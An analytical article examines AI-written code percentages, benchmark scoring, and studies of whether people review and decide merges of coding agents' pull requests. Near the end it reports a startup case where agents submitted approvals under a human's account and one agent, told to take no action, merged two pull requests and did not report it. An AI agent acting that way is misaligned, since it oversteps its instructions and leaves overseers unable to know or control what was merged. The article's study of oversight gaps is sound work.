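Fable 5.2's 49.1% is an average score, not the share of its solutions that maintainers would merge. A solution scores zero if it fails any "blocking" criterion, and otherwise earns a weighted share of the available points. A model that fails a blocking criterion on five of ten tasks and earns 90% of the points on each of the others scores 45%, even though half of its solutions met every blocking criterion. If all tasks count equally, Fable 5.2 met every blocking criterion in at least 49.1% of its attempts, and probably in more.

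The standard is also stricter than the one many real projects apply. Cognition's reviewers often found problems that the projects had missed in the code they merged, and in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from the original pull request. In one case, an agent checking the tasks found a security vulnerability in the project's own version. A model that scores below 50% on FrontierCode could therefore have a much higher merge rate in everyday use, especially on simpler tasks and when a developer corrects its mistakes as it works.

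## Reading company claims about the share of code written by AI

The percentages companies announce for AI-written code are hard to compare because companies count different things. Even at Anthropic, statements made between January and May 2026 range from 70% to "pretty much 100%".

### What the companies have said

Some of the best-known figures come from prepared statements. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave one on an earnings call (Fortune, 2024) and another at a company conference (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). Others are passing remarks. Nolan (2026) collected several from social media and company spokespeople in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. TechSpot, a technology news site, took one from a podcast, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* quotes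 one from an interview. Only one figure in the table below comes with a definition, and it is from Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*.

| Date | Who | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Sundar Pichai, Google | More than a quarter of all new code | Fortune |
| April 2025 | Pichai | Around 30% | Kanchwala |
| April 2025 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 20–30% of code in repositories and some projects "written by software" | TechSpot |
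| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% of new code | Kanchwala |
| October 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 90% is "absolutely true", then "on many teams" | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code | "Pretty much 100%" across Anthropic | Nolan |
| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70–90% across the company | Nolan |
| January 2026 | "Roon", a researcher at OpenAI | 100% of his own code | Nolan |
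| April 2026 | Pichai | 75% of new code, "AI-generated and approved by engineers" | Kanchwala |
| May 2026 | Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief | "90%-plus" | TechSpot |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's report | More than 80% of the code merged, as of May | Anthropic |

Taken literally, Nadella's statement was about all the code in Microsoft's repositories, while Pichai's was about new code. Suppose a repository holds 10 million lines and AI writes all of the million lines added over the next year. AI's share of new code is then 100%, but its share of the repository is about 9%. If AI had written 20 to 30% of everything in Microsoft's repositories by April 2025, that would have been far more impressive than Google's figure. Nadella probably meant recent code, which is how Nolan reports the remark. Nadella's phrase "written by software" could also cover older programs that generate code without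 AI.

OpenAI's entry is one researcher's description of his own work, so it can't be used as a company-wide figure. Meta's best-known number is a target for 2026, when the company reportedly wants 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If every engineer commits the same amount of code, Meta could meet that target with AI involved in only about 49% of its code.

TechSpot also lists figures from smaller companies, including about 50% at Robinhood, 60% at Airbnb and more than 65% of new code at Snap. It warns that the figures aren't always comparable, because some refer to new code and others to shipped code or AI-assisted work.

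Newer figures are scarce. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), published on 21 October, still uses Google's number from April. A week later, Ducellier (2026) gave a new figure for Anthropic in a headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* ("90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude"). The article is about Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The headline doesn't make clear whether "Claude's code" means the Claude Code product, the software behind the Claude models or everything the company writes. Anyone citing the 90% would do better to find the exact sentence in the filing, because a company faces legal consequences for misleading investors there and probably drafted it more carefully than a podcast answer.

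### What a percentage can count

The oldest approach suits code completion. The editor records how many characters the developer types and how many they accept from the tool's suggestions. If a developer types 20 characters and accepts 80, the AI share is 80%. If they delete half of the suggestion a minute later, the figure stays at 80% unless the editor also tracks deletions. This approach misses code that an agent writes outside the editor, so the figure becomes meaningless if a company moves from completion to agents without changing its method.

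Counting lines in merged commits gives a figure closer to what ends up in the product. But the company has to work out where each line came from and decide how to count AI-drafted lines that a person then edited. Rahul Sonwalkar, founder of the AI company Julius AI, told The Information in autumn 2025 that he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or "initially drafted" 90% of the code for frontends, the parts of websites and apps that users interact with. A developer might rewrite most of a draft before merging it, so AI could draft 90% of the code but write a much smaller share of what is merged.

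A company can also count the commits that carry an AI trailer. This is quick, but it counts the whole commit as AI-written even if a person wrote most of it.

The last option is to count the pull requests that agents opened. Agents opened more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). A five-line correction and a 5,000-line feature each count as one pull request, so the 40% can't be converted into a share of code.

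GitHub's figure is also about twice the 21% that Amplifying found in its sample of public pull requests in late October. Private repositories could explain the gap. If 110 million pull requests were just over 40% of the total, there were nearly 275 million in September. Amplifying's estimates imply only about 45 million public pull requests a month. If both totals are roughly right, most pull requests are in private repositories, which outside researchers can't see and where agents may well be more common.

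### One week, three percentages

Take an invented company that sells concert tickets. In one week, its developers and their tools produce the following code.

| Origin | Lines |
|---|---|
| Agents, merged | 9,000 |
| Code completion, merged | 1,000 |
| Developers typing, merged | 6,000 |
| Ordinary tools that generate files without AI, merged | 4,000 |
| Agents' throwaway scripts, never merged | 14,000 |

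The company merges 50 pull requests that week. Agents opened 15 of them, and developers opened the other 35, often with code that an agent had written on their computers.

The chief executive could truthfully announce any of these figures:

- AI wrote 80% of the code, counting everything that people or AI wrote, including scripts (24,000 of 30,000 lines).
- AI wrote 50% of the code, counting all merged lines (10,000 of 20,000).
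- AI agents opened 30% of the merged pull requests (15 of 50).

Smaller decisions can change the result nearly as much. If the company leaves out the 4,000 lines from ordinary tools, the share rises from 50% to 63%. If 5,000 of the agents' merged lines are tests, and the company excludes those instead, the share falls to 33%. An agent that spends the week deleting obsolete code adds nothing to any of these counts, though that may be the most useful work anyone did.

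The figure can also change for reasons unrelated to how people use AI. Suppose everyone works the same way the following week, but an update to some outside code makes the ordinary tools generate 20,000 lines instead of 4,000. AI's share of merged lines then drops from 50% to 28%.

### Which companies explain their method

Anthropic explains its figure in more detail than the other companies in the table. In a footnote to its June 2026 report, it defines its figure of more than 80% as the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It includes lines generated by ordinary tools in the total but doesn't credit them to Claude, and it admits that its attribution system has gaps. Both the tool-generated lines and the gaps lower the figure. For example, if ordinary tools generated one in nine merged lines, 80% of all lines would be 90% of the lines written by a person or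 Claude.

The footnote leaves some questions open. It doesn't cover deleted lines, test code or lines that a person edited after Claude wrote them.

Anthropic also sells a tool that lets customers produce similar statistics. According to Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, the tool matches records of Claude Code sessions with GitHub commits and pull requests, and counts code as assisted only where it has high confidence that Claude Code was involved. The same page says that 70–90% of Anthropic's own code, across teams, is written "with Claude Code assistance". The spokesperson gave Nolan the same range, but Nolan's article describes it as the share of code that AI wrote. "Assisted" is a weaker claim, since it could include a function that a developer wrote and Claude Code corrected.

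The other statements in the table give no method. In his sentence about the 75%, Pichai doesn't define new code or say how much of a line AI has to write before Google treats it as AI-generated. The number is also less exact than in the headlines, because Pichai said "nearly 75%" in his conference speech.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 90%

In March 2025, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October, in an interview with Marc Benioff of Salesforce, he said this was now "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. Several news articles reported the 90% figure without that qualification.

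Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded later that month that the claim was wrong on the usual reading. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged across Anthropic, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. If the count included all code that was useful in some way, such as single-use scripts, the share would be closer to 90%, but Redwood doubted that many people had understood Amodei to mean this.

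Redwood's 50% figure is an estimate based on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check it. Amodei may have been estimating too, given the wide range he offered in September 2025, when he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code.

Redwood also asked Anthropic to publish an official figure and specify what it included. The footnote in *When AI builds itself* provides much of this information, though it doesn't mention Redwood. It explains that Anthropic leaders' estimates of "90% or more" include scripts and experimental code, whereas the figure of more than 80% covers only lines merged to production. Redwood had identified the same distinction eight months earlier. This distinction also explains the apparent contradiction in May 2026 between the finance chief's "90%-plus" and the report's lower figure.

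The footnote gives no figure for October 2025, so it doesn't settle who was right then. Redwood had expected the prediction to come true, under a reasonable definition, 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's figure for May 2026 fits that forecast fairly well. The figure may have been below 90% on the company's own count, but leaving out the lines from ordinary tools could have raised it to 90% or more.

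People can misquote a number even when it is clearly defined. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* traces a social media post that misreported 80% of Anthropic's merged code as 80% of its engineers.

### What the figures are good for

The best argument for these figures is that they are easy to collect. A company can count its merged lines automatically every month, while measuring how much faster its engineers work takes careful experiments. Redwood Research, despite its criticism, thought that AI's share of merged lines might be worth tracking for this reason.

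If a company keeps its definition fixed, its figures can also show whether the share of AI-written code is rising or falling, even if the figures themselves are wrong. If it always misses a fifth of its AI-written lines, a true rise from 25% to 75% appears as a rise from 20% to 60%, and its managers would still see a large increase.

Google's figures look like such a series. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. A rise that large is unlikely to come from a change of definition alone, but part of it could, since Google's engineers started using agents more during this period and the company may have adjusted its count to include agent-written code.

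Outside measurements can provide a rough check. Nolan cites a January 2026 study in *Science*, which found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions from US developers on GitHub. EconoTimes cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Both figures are below the 50% that Google gave for autumn 2025, but neither contradicts it, because they cover different people and different code, and Google's engineers have unusually good access to AI tools.

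A rising share doesn't necessarily mean that people write less code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, when Claude's share was still tiny. At that rate, an engineer who merged 100 lines in 2024 would merge 800 in the same time in 2026. If 80% of those are attributed to Claude, the other 160 still exceed the engineer's entire 2024 output, though some are probably Claude's too because of gaps in attribution. Even so, most of Claude's 640 lines add to what people used to write rather than replace it. For review, the growth from 100 lines to 800 matters more than the 80%, because someone has to check all 800.

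The share also doesn't show how much more useful work gets done. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was higher, that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower, and says the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

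### Questions to ask about any claim

Four questions catch most of the problems with these figures.

- Share of what? The answer should name a unit, such as lines or pull requests, and list what the company leaves out. It should also say whether AI "wrote" the code or "assisted" with it.
- Merged where? A share of production code is more informative than a share that includes experiments and scripts, and one team's figure may be far from the company's average. Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code in January 2026, when the spokesperson's range for the whole company started at 70%.
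- Over which period? Chime, a financial technology company, reported that the AI-assisted share of the code it shipped rose from 29% to 84% in four months, according to TechSpot. At that speed, a figure from last spring is nearly useless, and a jump that sudden is also a reason to ask whether the definition changed.
- Reviewed by whom? Most of the statements in the table don't mention review at all. Cherny wrote that he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all entirely written by Claude, but the post doesn't reveal whether anyone else looked at them.

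Pichai said that engineers "approved" Google's AI-written code, and The Decoder reported that human developers "reviewed" it. Google already required an engineer to approve changes before it had coding agents, so "approved" may describe only the normal procedure. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, so even a claim that every change is "reviewed" wouldn't necessarily mean that a person had read it.

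## Establishing whether a person reviewed the change

Outsiders usually can't check a company's claim that people review its AI-written code, but on a public project anyone can open the record of a pull request and see who took part before the merge. Researchers who have done this for agents' pull requests found someone other than the agent involved in from 16% to almost 90% of them. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a review and whose reviews they included.

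### Sorting merged pull requests into four classes

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take every pull request merged in the period.
2. Collect the reviews and comments that each one received before the merge.
3. Remove those that came from bots.
4. Separate the author's account from everyone else's.
5. Put each pull request into one of four classes: no recorded human review, author-only, one other person, or several people.

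"Author-only" means that the only person in the discussion is the one who opened the pull request or ran the agent.

GitHub stores formal reviews, comments on particular lines and general discussion separately, so a researcher who downloads only one of these will count too many pull requests as unreviewed. Each formal review has a verdict, an account, a time and the revision it applies to, and *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) uses all four to check approvals. The time rules out reviews added after the merge, and the revision shows whether the code changed after the review. If an agent adds 400 lines after the last review, the pull request still has a recorded human review, but that review does not cover the new lines.

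Removing bots takes some manual work, since many automated accounts are registered as ordinary users. Duma and colleagues flagged busy accounts with names containing terms such as "ci" or "automation", then inspected them by hand. They removed 588 comments from agents' pull requests and 539 from people's. Approvals now need the same check, because GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that Copilot's reviewer can submit approvals that count towards the number a repository requires, although the feature is off by default. No filter will catch an agent that approves changes through a person's account, as agents did at the startup Manji describes.

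Bots can make a project look much better reviewed than it is. In the five projects where Qi and colleagues compared agents with people, 89% of agents' pull requests and 95% of people's had a review or comment from an account other than the author's. As worded, that count includes AI reviewers. Approvals from other accounts were much less common.

Separating the author's account from others gives different results depending on which account the agent uses to open the pull request. Suppose Priya asks an agent to fix the postage for islands, reads the result, comments "looks right" and merges it. If she uses Copilot, Copilot's own account opens the pull request, so her comment counts as coming from another person. If she uses Claude Code, her own account opens it, so the same comment counts as the author's and the pull request is classed as author-only.

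To treat these cases alike, a researcher has to find out who ran the agent. This is often possible with Copilot because, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, it finishes a task by requesting a review from the person who assigned it. The researcher then has to decide whether that person is the author or a reviewer, and that decision can reverse the result.

The last two classes also need a clear rule. If Priya answers a question from one colleague, the discussion includes two people but belongs under "one other person", because only one of them is not the author.

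### Agents' pull requests up to July 2025

Duma and colleagues examined all 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's subset of popular repositories, merged or not. They also compared 5,574 pull requests by people with the 9,616 agent pull requests from the same repositories, and fetched missing reviews from GitHub. They sorted pull requests by whether AI agents, people or both had reviewed them, rather than using the four classes.

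| Who left a review | All agent pull requests | Agents, shared repositories | People, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI agents | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Only people | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| **Any person** | **15.9%** | **30.1%** | **30.8%** |

These percentages come from the study's counts. Its text gives 40.34% as the share of reviewed agent pull requests that both people and AI reviewed, but the counts give 31.1%.

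People took part in 15.9% of pull requests by agents and 30.8% of those by people, but most of that gap comes from where the agents were working. In the shared repositories, people took part about equally often whether an agent or a person had written the code. In the remaining repositories, the counts imply that people took part in only 10% of the agent pull requests.

In the shared repositories, 26% of the comments people wrote on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people. Equal participation therefore doesn't mean people evaluated the code equally often.

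The 61.4% is the share of agent pull requests without a recorded review by anyone, including AI. The share without recorded human participation was 84%. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) incorrectly cites the 61.4% as the share without human review records.

*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) used the same dataset and appears to reach the opposite result. In 78.9% of 25,264 pull requests from Copilot, Codex and Claude Code, opened between May and July 2025, a single developer both reviewed the agent's work and committed code.

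The difference probably comes from the definitions. Raida also counts whoever merged or closed the pull request as a participant, and treats a commit as human unless it carries the name of an agent or bot. Codex, the main agent in this dataset, works through its user's account and rarely signs its commits. A developer who ran Codex and merged the result without reading it would therefore probably count as both a reviewer and a committer. The 78.9% is good evidence that one person usually handled an agent's pull request, but weak evidence that the person reviewed it.

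Other researchers do find a gap in review rates between agents and people. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied merged pull requests opened in June and July 2025, in repositories with more than 100 stars. Of people's pull requests, 72–73% received an outside review. When agents changed only application code, the rate was 47.5% in one dataset and 52.5% in another. When they also changed deployment files, it was higher in the first dataset (53.1%) but lower in the second (36.2%), so the effect of changing those files is unclear.

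Among contributors without permission to merge, an agent's pull request still had 63.7% lower odds of human review than a person's. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if people's pull requests had a 73% chance of review, agents' pull requests would have a chance of about 50%.

This is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal rates that Duma and colleagues found in shared repositories. One possible reason is that agents do more of their work in projects that review less. Comparing pull requests within the same repositories largely removes that effect. Soualhi and Suleiman also looked only at merged pull requests, while Duma and colleagues included rejected and open ones. Both studies used pull requests from 2025, so neither result describes current practice.

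### A falling no-review rate

Agarwal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, followed projects for longer. They started with repositories in LogicStar's records from 15 May to 12 November 2025 and kept the 16,317 that had at least 10 stars and at least one pull request each from an agent and a person. From these they drew a random sample of 3,000 that preserved the mix of busy and quiet projects and of light and heavy agent use. They could retrieve 2,860, because the others had been deleted, renamed or made private. They downloaded each project's pull requests from January 2020 to February 2026, more than 2.5 million in total.

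Across all merged agent pull requests, the share merged without review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the steady 14% for pull requests written by people.

The median time to merge agents' pull requests also rose, from roughly 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026. This fits with people spending more time on review, but the median for people's pull requests rose too, from about five hours to eight, so something else may have slowed both.

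Projects skipped review more often for some types of change than others, especially when agents wrote them. Among projects that merged some work unreviewed, the no-review rate for agents was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For people, it ranged only from 8% to 14% across types of change. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects decide which agent changes to review by how risky they seem. An unreviewed test can hide a fault, even though tests look harmless because customers never run them. For example, if an agent writes a test to match its own faulty postage calculation, the test will pass and make the fault harder to find.

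Individual projects may not have become as strict as the overall trend suggests. Some projects merging agents' work in February 2026 weren't doing so in May 2025, and these later adopters may have been more careful from the start. The mix of agents may also have changed. If developers moved from an agent whose work they check privately to one whose work they check on GitHub, the no-review rate would fall even if they read as much as before.

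Agarwal and colleagues also report that the share of projects merging all their agent pull requests without review fell from 34% to 13%. Part of this drop could reflect projects using agents more, because a project that merges more agent pull requests is less likely to leave all of them unreviewed. If each pull request had an independent 34% chance of going unreviewed, a project that merged one in a month would have a 34% chance of reviewing none, while a project that merged two would have a 12% chance. The effect would be smaller in real projects because their review habits are consistent, but the share would still fall.

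I would not read too much into the fact that agents and people ended up with similar rates, either.

 Someone wrote each of the unreviewed human pull requests, so at least one person knows that code. Possibly nobody has read the agents' ones.

### Why the same study also reports 34.5% and 30.5%

Agarwal and colleagues give a second pair of no-review rates, 34.5% for agents and 30.5% for people. They calculated each project's rate over the whole period and then averaged those rates, so a project with ten pull requests counts as much as one with a thousand.

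The two methods can give very different rates. In an invented example, a large project merges 990 agent pull requests, 99 of them (10%) without review, and a lone developer merges 10, eight of them (80%) without review. Overall, 107 of the 1,000 pull requests (10.7%) were merged without review, but the average of the two projects' rates is 45%.

The average for agents is also higher because it includes the early months, when most of their work went unreviewed. The rate for people barely changed, so the early months can't explain their 30.5%. Projects with few pull requests must be raising that average.

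The pooled rate better measures how much agent-written work enters projects without review. The median project's no-review rate was close to zero in every month, so the average across projects does not describe a typical one. A minority of projects that merge most of their work unreviewed account for much of that average.

### Is the person who ran the agent an author or a reviewer?

The same project averages give the following shares for the four classes.

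| Class | Agents' merged pull requests | People's merged pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded human review | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Author-only | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

For agents, "author-only" means the only person in the discussion was the one who ran the agent. If the agent is the author, that person is an independent reviewer, and the last three classes count as independent review (40.1 + 4.6 + 20.8 = 65.5%). If the agent is a tool and the person running it is the author, only the last two count (4.6 + 20.8 = 25.4%).

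The figure for people's pull requests is 18.7 + 29.3 = 48.0%. Agents' pull requests therefore receive independent review either much more often than people's or little more than half as often, depending on how independent review is defined.

The case for treating the agent as the author is that the person running it may have typed one sentence and written none of the code. They read the code for the first time, as a colleague would, and may notice mistakes that a human author would overlook in their own work.

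But this definition gives agents' pull requests an extra potential reviewer. On a project with one developer, that developer can independently review an agent's change but not their own. This accounts for some of the apparent advantage of agents' pull requests over people's.

The case for treating the person as the author is that they chose the task, wrote the instructions and probably want the work finished. If Priya misunderstood which islands pay extra, she could give the agent the wrong rule and then approve code that follows it perfectly. Counting her as independent would also let one person put a change into the product alone, which is something managers at Microsoft wanted review to prevent. GitHub takes this side. If a repository requires approvals, an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count.

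Counting the people involved avoids the dispute. Every human-written pull request has at least one person who knows the code, and 48.0% have a second who commented or reviewed. Both shares are lower for agents' pull requests, of which 65.5% have at least one person on record as taking part in the review and at most 25.4% have both the person who ran the agent and someone else.

For questions about oversight, it makes more sense to treat the person who ran the agent as the author. Their review still matters, but the no-review rate already accounts for it. If a study publishes all four classes, readers can decide for themselves whether to count that person as the author.

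Agarwal and colleagues compared agents with people within each of 1,553 projects and found a clearly higher author-only share for agents, so one-person projects don't fully explain the difference. The cause is less certain because, as *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) points out, how often a second person appears also depends on branch protection and on how each tool handles pull requests.

### A small sample from 2026

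The Carnegie Mellon data end in February 2026. Amplifying's *Autonomy* reports that 44.3% of 230 agent pull requests merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026 had no human reviewer. Those pull requests came only from repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least 10 stars. Amplifying's figures for individual agents imply a share of about 63% across all the repositories it sampled.

Amplifying counts a pull request as reviewed only if a person other than the author reviewed it, so much of what Agarwal and colleagues call author-only counts as unreviewed. The closest equivalent in their study is the sum of the first two classes, 74.6%. The repositories and dates also differ. With these differences, the 44.3% doesn't show that the no-review rate jumped after falling to 12%.

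Amplifying's rule relies on accounts, so Priya's problem recurs. Her review counts if she used Copilot, which has its own account, but not if she used Claude Code. This may partly explain why 78.3% of Copilot's pull requests had a human reviewer, compared with 33.3% of Claude Code's. It can't be the only reason, since Devin also has its own account and only 41.7% of its pull requests had a human reviewer.

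The sample of 230 pull requests is also too small to track small changes reliably, because chance alone can move the result by about six percentage points in either direction. In a later version of Amplifying's *Autonomy*, covering 16 July to 14 August, 54.5% of 268 pull requests had no human reviewer. The November edition of Amplifying's market report gives 56% for 30 July to 28 August, and the December edition repeats that figure. The two periods overlap, so the figures don't independently confirm a rise.

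Some of the increase comes from a change in which agents were included. ZCode, which wasn't in the earlier table, had a human reviewer on only 13.3% of its pull requests. The share of Claude Code's pull requests with a human reviewer rose from 33.3% to 44.4%.

Amplifying samples up to 120 pull requests from each agent, regardless of how much people use that agent. By late October, Claude Code accounted for about three quarters of the weekly pull requests that Amplifying attributed to the six main agents, so a rate weighted by volume would be closer to Claude Code's own. The share of Claude Code's pull requests without a human reviewer fell from 67% to 56%, so the overall rate could have fallen even though Amplifying's published rate rose.

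Both the November and December editions state that most merged agent work "still passes a human", directly above the statistic that 44% had a human reviewer. The statement was true of the May to June sample, in which 55.7% had one, and Amplifying seems not to have updated it.

### Reading that leaves no record

All of these studies miss developers who read a diff and merge it without comment, and colleagues who review a change together on a call or discuss it in a chat channel.

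Some projects review code in a separate tool and use GitHub mainly to publish the result. These are easier to deal with, because nearly all their pull requests, including those by people, will seem unreviewed. A researcher can look for projects with this pattern, read their contribution guidelines and leave those projects out.

Someone who edits an agent's code has probably read at least part of it, but a count of reviews and comments would miss this. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined 2,729 merged pull requests with no recorded back-and-forth between the developer and Copilot. In 38% of them, the developer had added commits. Another 46% had neither extra commits nor comments from the developer, so the record can't show whether anyone read them.

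Silent reading probably inflates the no-review rate more for Codex than for Copilot, because Copilot's users do more of their checking in public. Two developers who read every line could therefore have very different no-review rates because they use different agents.

The share of changes merged unread can be higher than the no-review rate. Suppose a team merges 100 pull requests and 20 have no recorded human review. Developers read 12 of those without recording a review, which leaves eight unread. On 15 of the other 80, the only human comment is "fix the failing test", from someone who never opened the diff. The team has merged 23 unread changes, more than the 20 with no recorded review.

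A company can determine whether someone reviewed a change more reliably than an outside researcher can, for example by logging which diffs its developers open, as Google did. It could also pick a few dozen merged pull requests at random each month and ask the people involved, within a day or two, whether anyone had read the code. Some would exaggerate, but asking them to explain what the change does would make that harder.

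## Establishing who decided to merge

Even if a person reviewed a change, another person or a program may have decided to merge it. GitHub records which accounts approved and merged a pull request, but neither account has to belong to whoever made the decision.

The account GitHub lists as merging a pull request may not show who decided to merge it. Suppose Priya reads an agent's fix for island postage, is happy with it, and tells her team's merge bot to merge it once the tests pass. GitHub then shows a merge by the bot, although Priya made the decision. Her colleague Tom has an agent logged in to his GitHub account. While Tom is at lunch, the agent reviews, approves and merges another pull request without any person deciding that it should. GitHub shows that Tom approved and merged the change.

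### Five steps in a merge

Getting a change into the main branch takes five steps, and a different person or program can do each one. The table is adapted from Manji, who used similar steps to work out what a project's records can prove.

| Step | What happens | What GitHub records |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Someone writes the change and opens the pull request | The account that opened it, and any marks an agent left |
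| Reviewing | Someone examines the change | Any reviews and comments, with their accounts |
| Deciding | Someone judges that the change should go in | Nothing |
| Approving | Someone submits a formal approval | The account, revision and time |
| Executing | Someone carries out the merge | The account and time |

Researchers usually infer the decision from the approval or the merge. That was fairly safe when only Tom used Tom's account.

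### Merges that bots carried out

In *Collaborator or Assistant?* (May 2026), Chung and Hassan tried to separate starting a change from authorising it. They sorted 29,585 completed pull requests from AIDev, mostly from April to July 2025, by which account made the first commit and which account merged the result. They classed an account as an agent if GitHub listed it as a bot or its username contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude", and as a person otherwise.

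Automation executed only 54 of the merges, or 0.24%. In 33 of those, a person had completed a review before the bot merged the change, so Chung and Hassan treat the decision as human. The other 21 had no recorded review. The public record would look the same whether someone had set the repository to merge anything that passed its tests or an agent had acted entirely on its own. Chung and Hassan therefore estimate that at most 0.07% of the 29,585 completed pull requests, including rejected ones, were merged autonomously. The 21 cases are about 0.09% of merges.

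The bound only covers merges by accounts that look automated. An agent that merged a change through its user's account would count as a person, and about 72% of the sample came from Codex and Claude Code, which normally work through users' accounts. Chung and Hassan also left out 1,334 busy Copilot pull requests because the data stopped after 30 events, often before the merge or rejection. The true rate in 2025 could therefore have been higher than 0.07%, even though some of the 21 merges probably followed a person's instructions.

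The accounts also make it hard to tell who started the work. People appear to have started at least 95% of the pull requests from Codex and Claude Code, while agents appear to have started at least 96% of those from Copilot, Cursor and Devin. But a developer who types a sentence into Codex has done about as much as one who assigns an issue to Copilot. Much of the difference may come from whose name each product puts on the first commit.

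Chung and Hassan also found that 90.3% of Copilot's pull requests went through a review phase, whereas 76.5% of Codex's went straight from development to a merge. In their model, a pull request enters the review phase as soon as anyone requests a review. Copilot requests one itself when it finishes a task, which must account for some of the 90.3%.

The contrast partly reverses in 34 repositories that used both groups of agents. There, 59.6% of the merges for Codex and Claude Code had a human approver, compared with 49.7% for the other three. Projects' rules therefore seem to explain part of the overall difference, and switching to Copilot may not by itself make a team's review stricter.

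### Approvals that agents submitted as a person

Public data can't show how often an agent acts through someone's account. Manji could investigate this at Bashi AI, a London startup, as its technical lead with access to the agents' transcripts. The company builds software that helps lenders analyse borrowers' confidential documents. It was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which outside auditors examine how a company protects customer data, and planned to use GitHub approvals as evidence that a second person had accepted each change.

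The engineering team of Manji and two software engineers merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji links 657 of these (84%) to agents. Of those, 229 carried an agent's mark, and the other 428 came from Manji's account, where Claude Code sessions opened nearly all the pull requests. No agent had its own GitHub account. One session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals as Manji, and another ran the merges.

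To find out which actions came from agents, Manji searched about 2,240 saved session files for commands that approve or merge pull requests. Manji then matched each command to a GitHub event that followed it within ten minutes, or within four hours for a script that waited for tests. Manji checked 30 matches by hand and found one mistake, where a different agent command had made the merge. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so this method couldn't cover the first eight weeks.

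From 28 September, when the team began working under its approval rule, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests, excluding those from a bot that updates outside code. Agent sessions submitted all 86 approvals. The account also made 317 merges in this period, and Manji traced 310 of them to agents' commands, scripts or automatic-merge settings.

Agents made only some of the decisions behind these numbers. Sometimes Manji decided and had a session submit the approval, and sometimes Manji told a session to review the change critically and left the decision to it. Nobody recorded which approvals were which, so nobody can tell them apart now.

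The rule applied continuously from 3 October. Over the next two weeks, the team merged 263 pull requests into the main branch, again excluding the update bot's. All 263 had an approval from an account other than the author's. An engineer's account had approved 192 of them. For the other 71 (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted as Manji.

In 57 of those 71 cases, marks on the change showed that an agent had also helped write the code. GitHub recorded one colleague approving another's work, although an agent had submitted the approval.

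Anywhere from none to all of the 71 merges could have happened without a person deciding on them. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so the same could be true of some of the other 192. One engineer described using agents to read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checking the findings and deciding whether to post it. By that account, a person did decide, but relied mostly on an agent's reading of the diff.

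An earlier incident shows that pull requests can be merged without anyone on the team deciding to merge them. On 19 August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. The team learned of it from a routine query, not from the agent's report. Manji's agents used the technical lead's login, so anyone reading the history would have thought the lead had merged them.

Bashi AI is one small company, and Manji directed the agents, managed both engineers and wrote the study with Claude's help, so the 27% can't serve as an estimate for other teams. But the same ambiguity about who decided to merge can arise wherever an agent has a developer's login and permission to approve pull requests.

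### Testing the record of a merge

Manji also wrote a test that a team can run on its own merges. A merge passes if, before it happened, an account other than the author's approved the exact revision that was merged and the required automated check passed on that revision.

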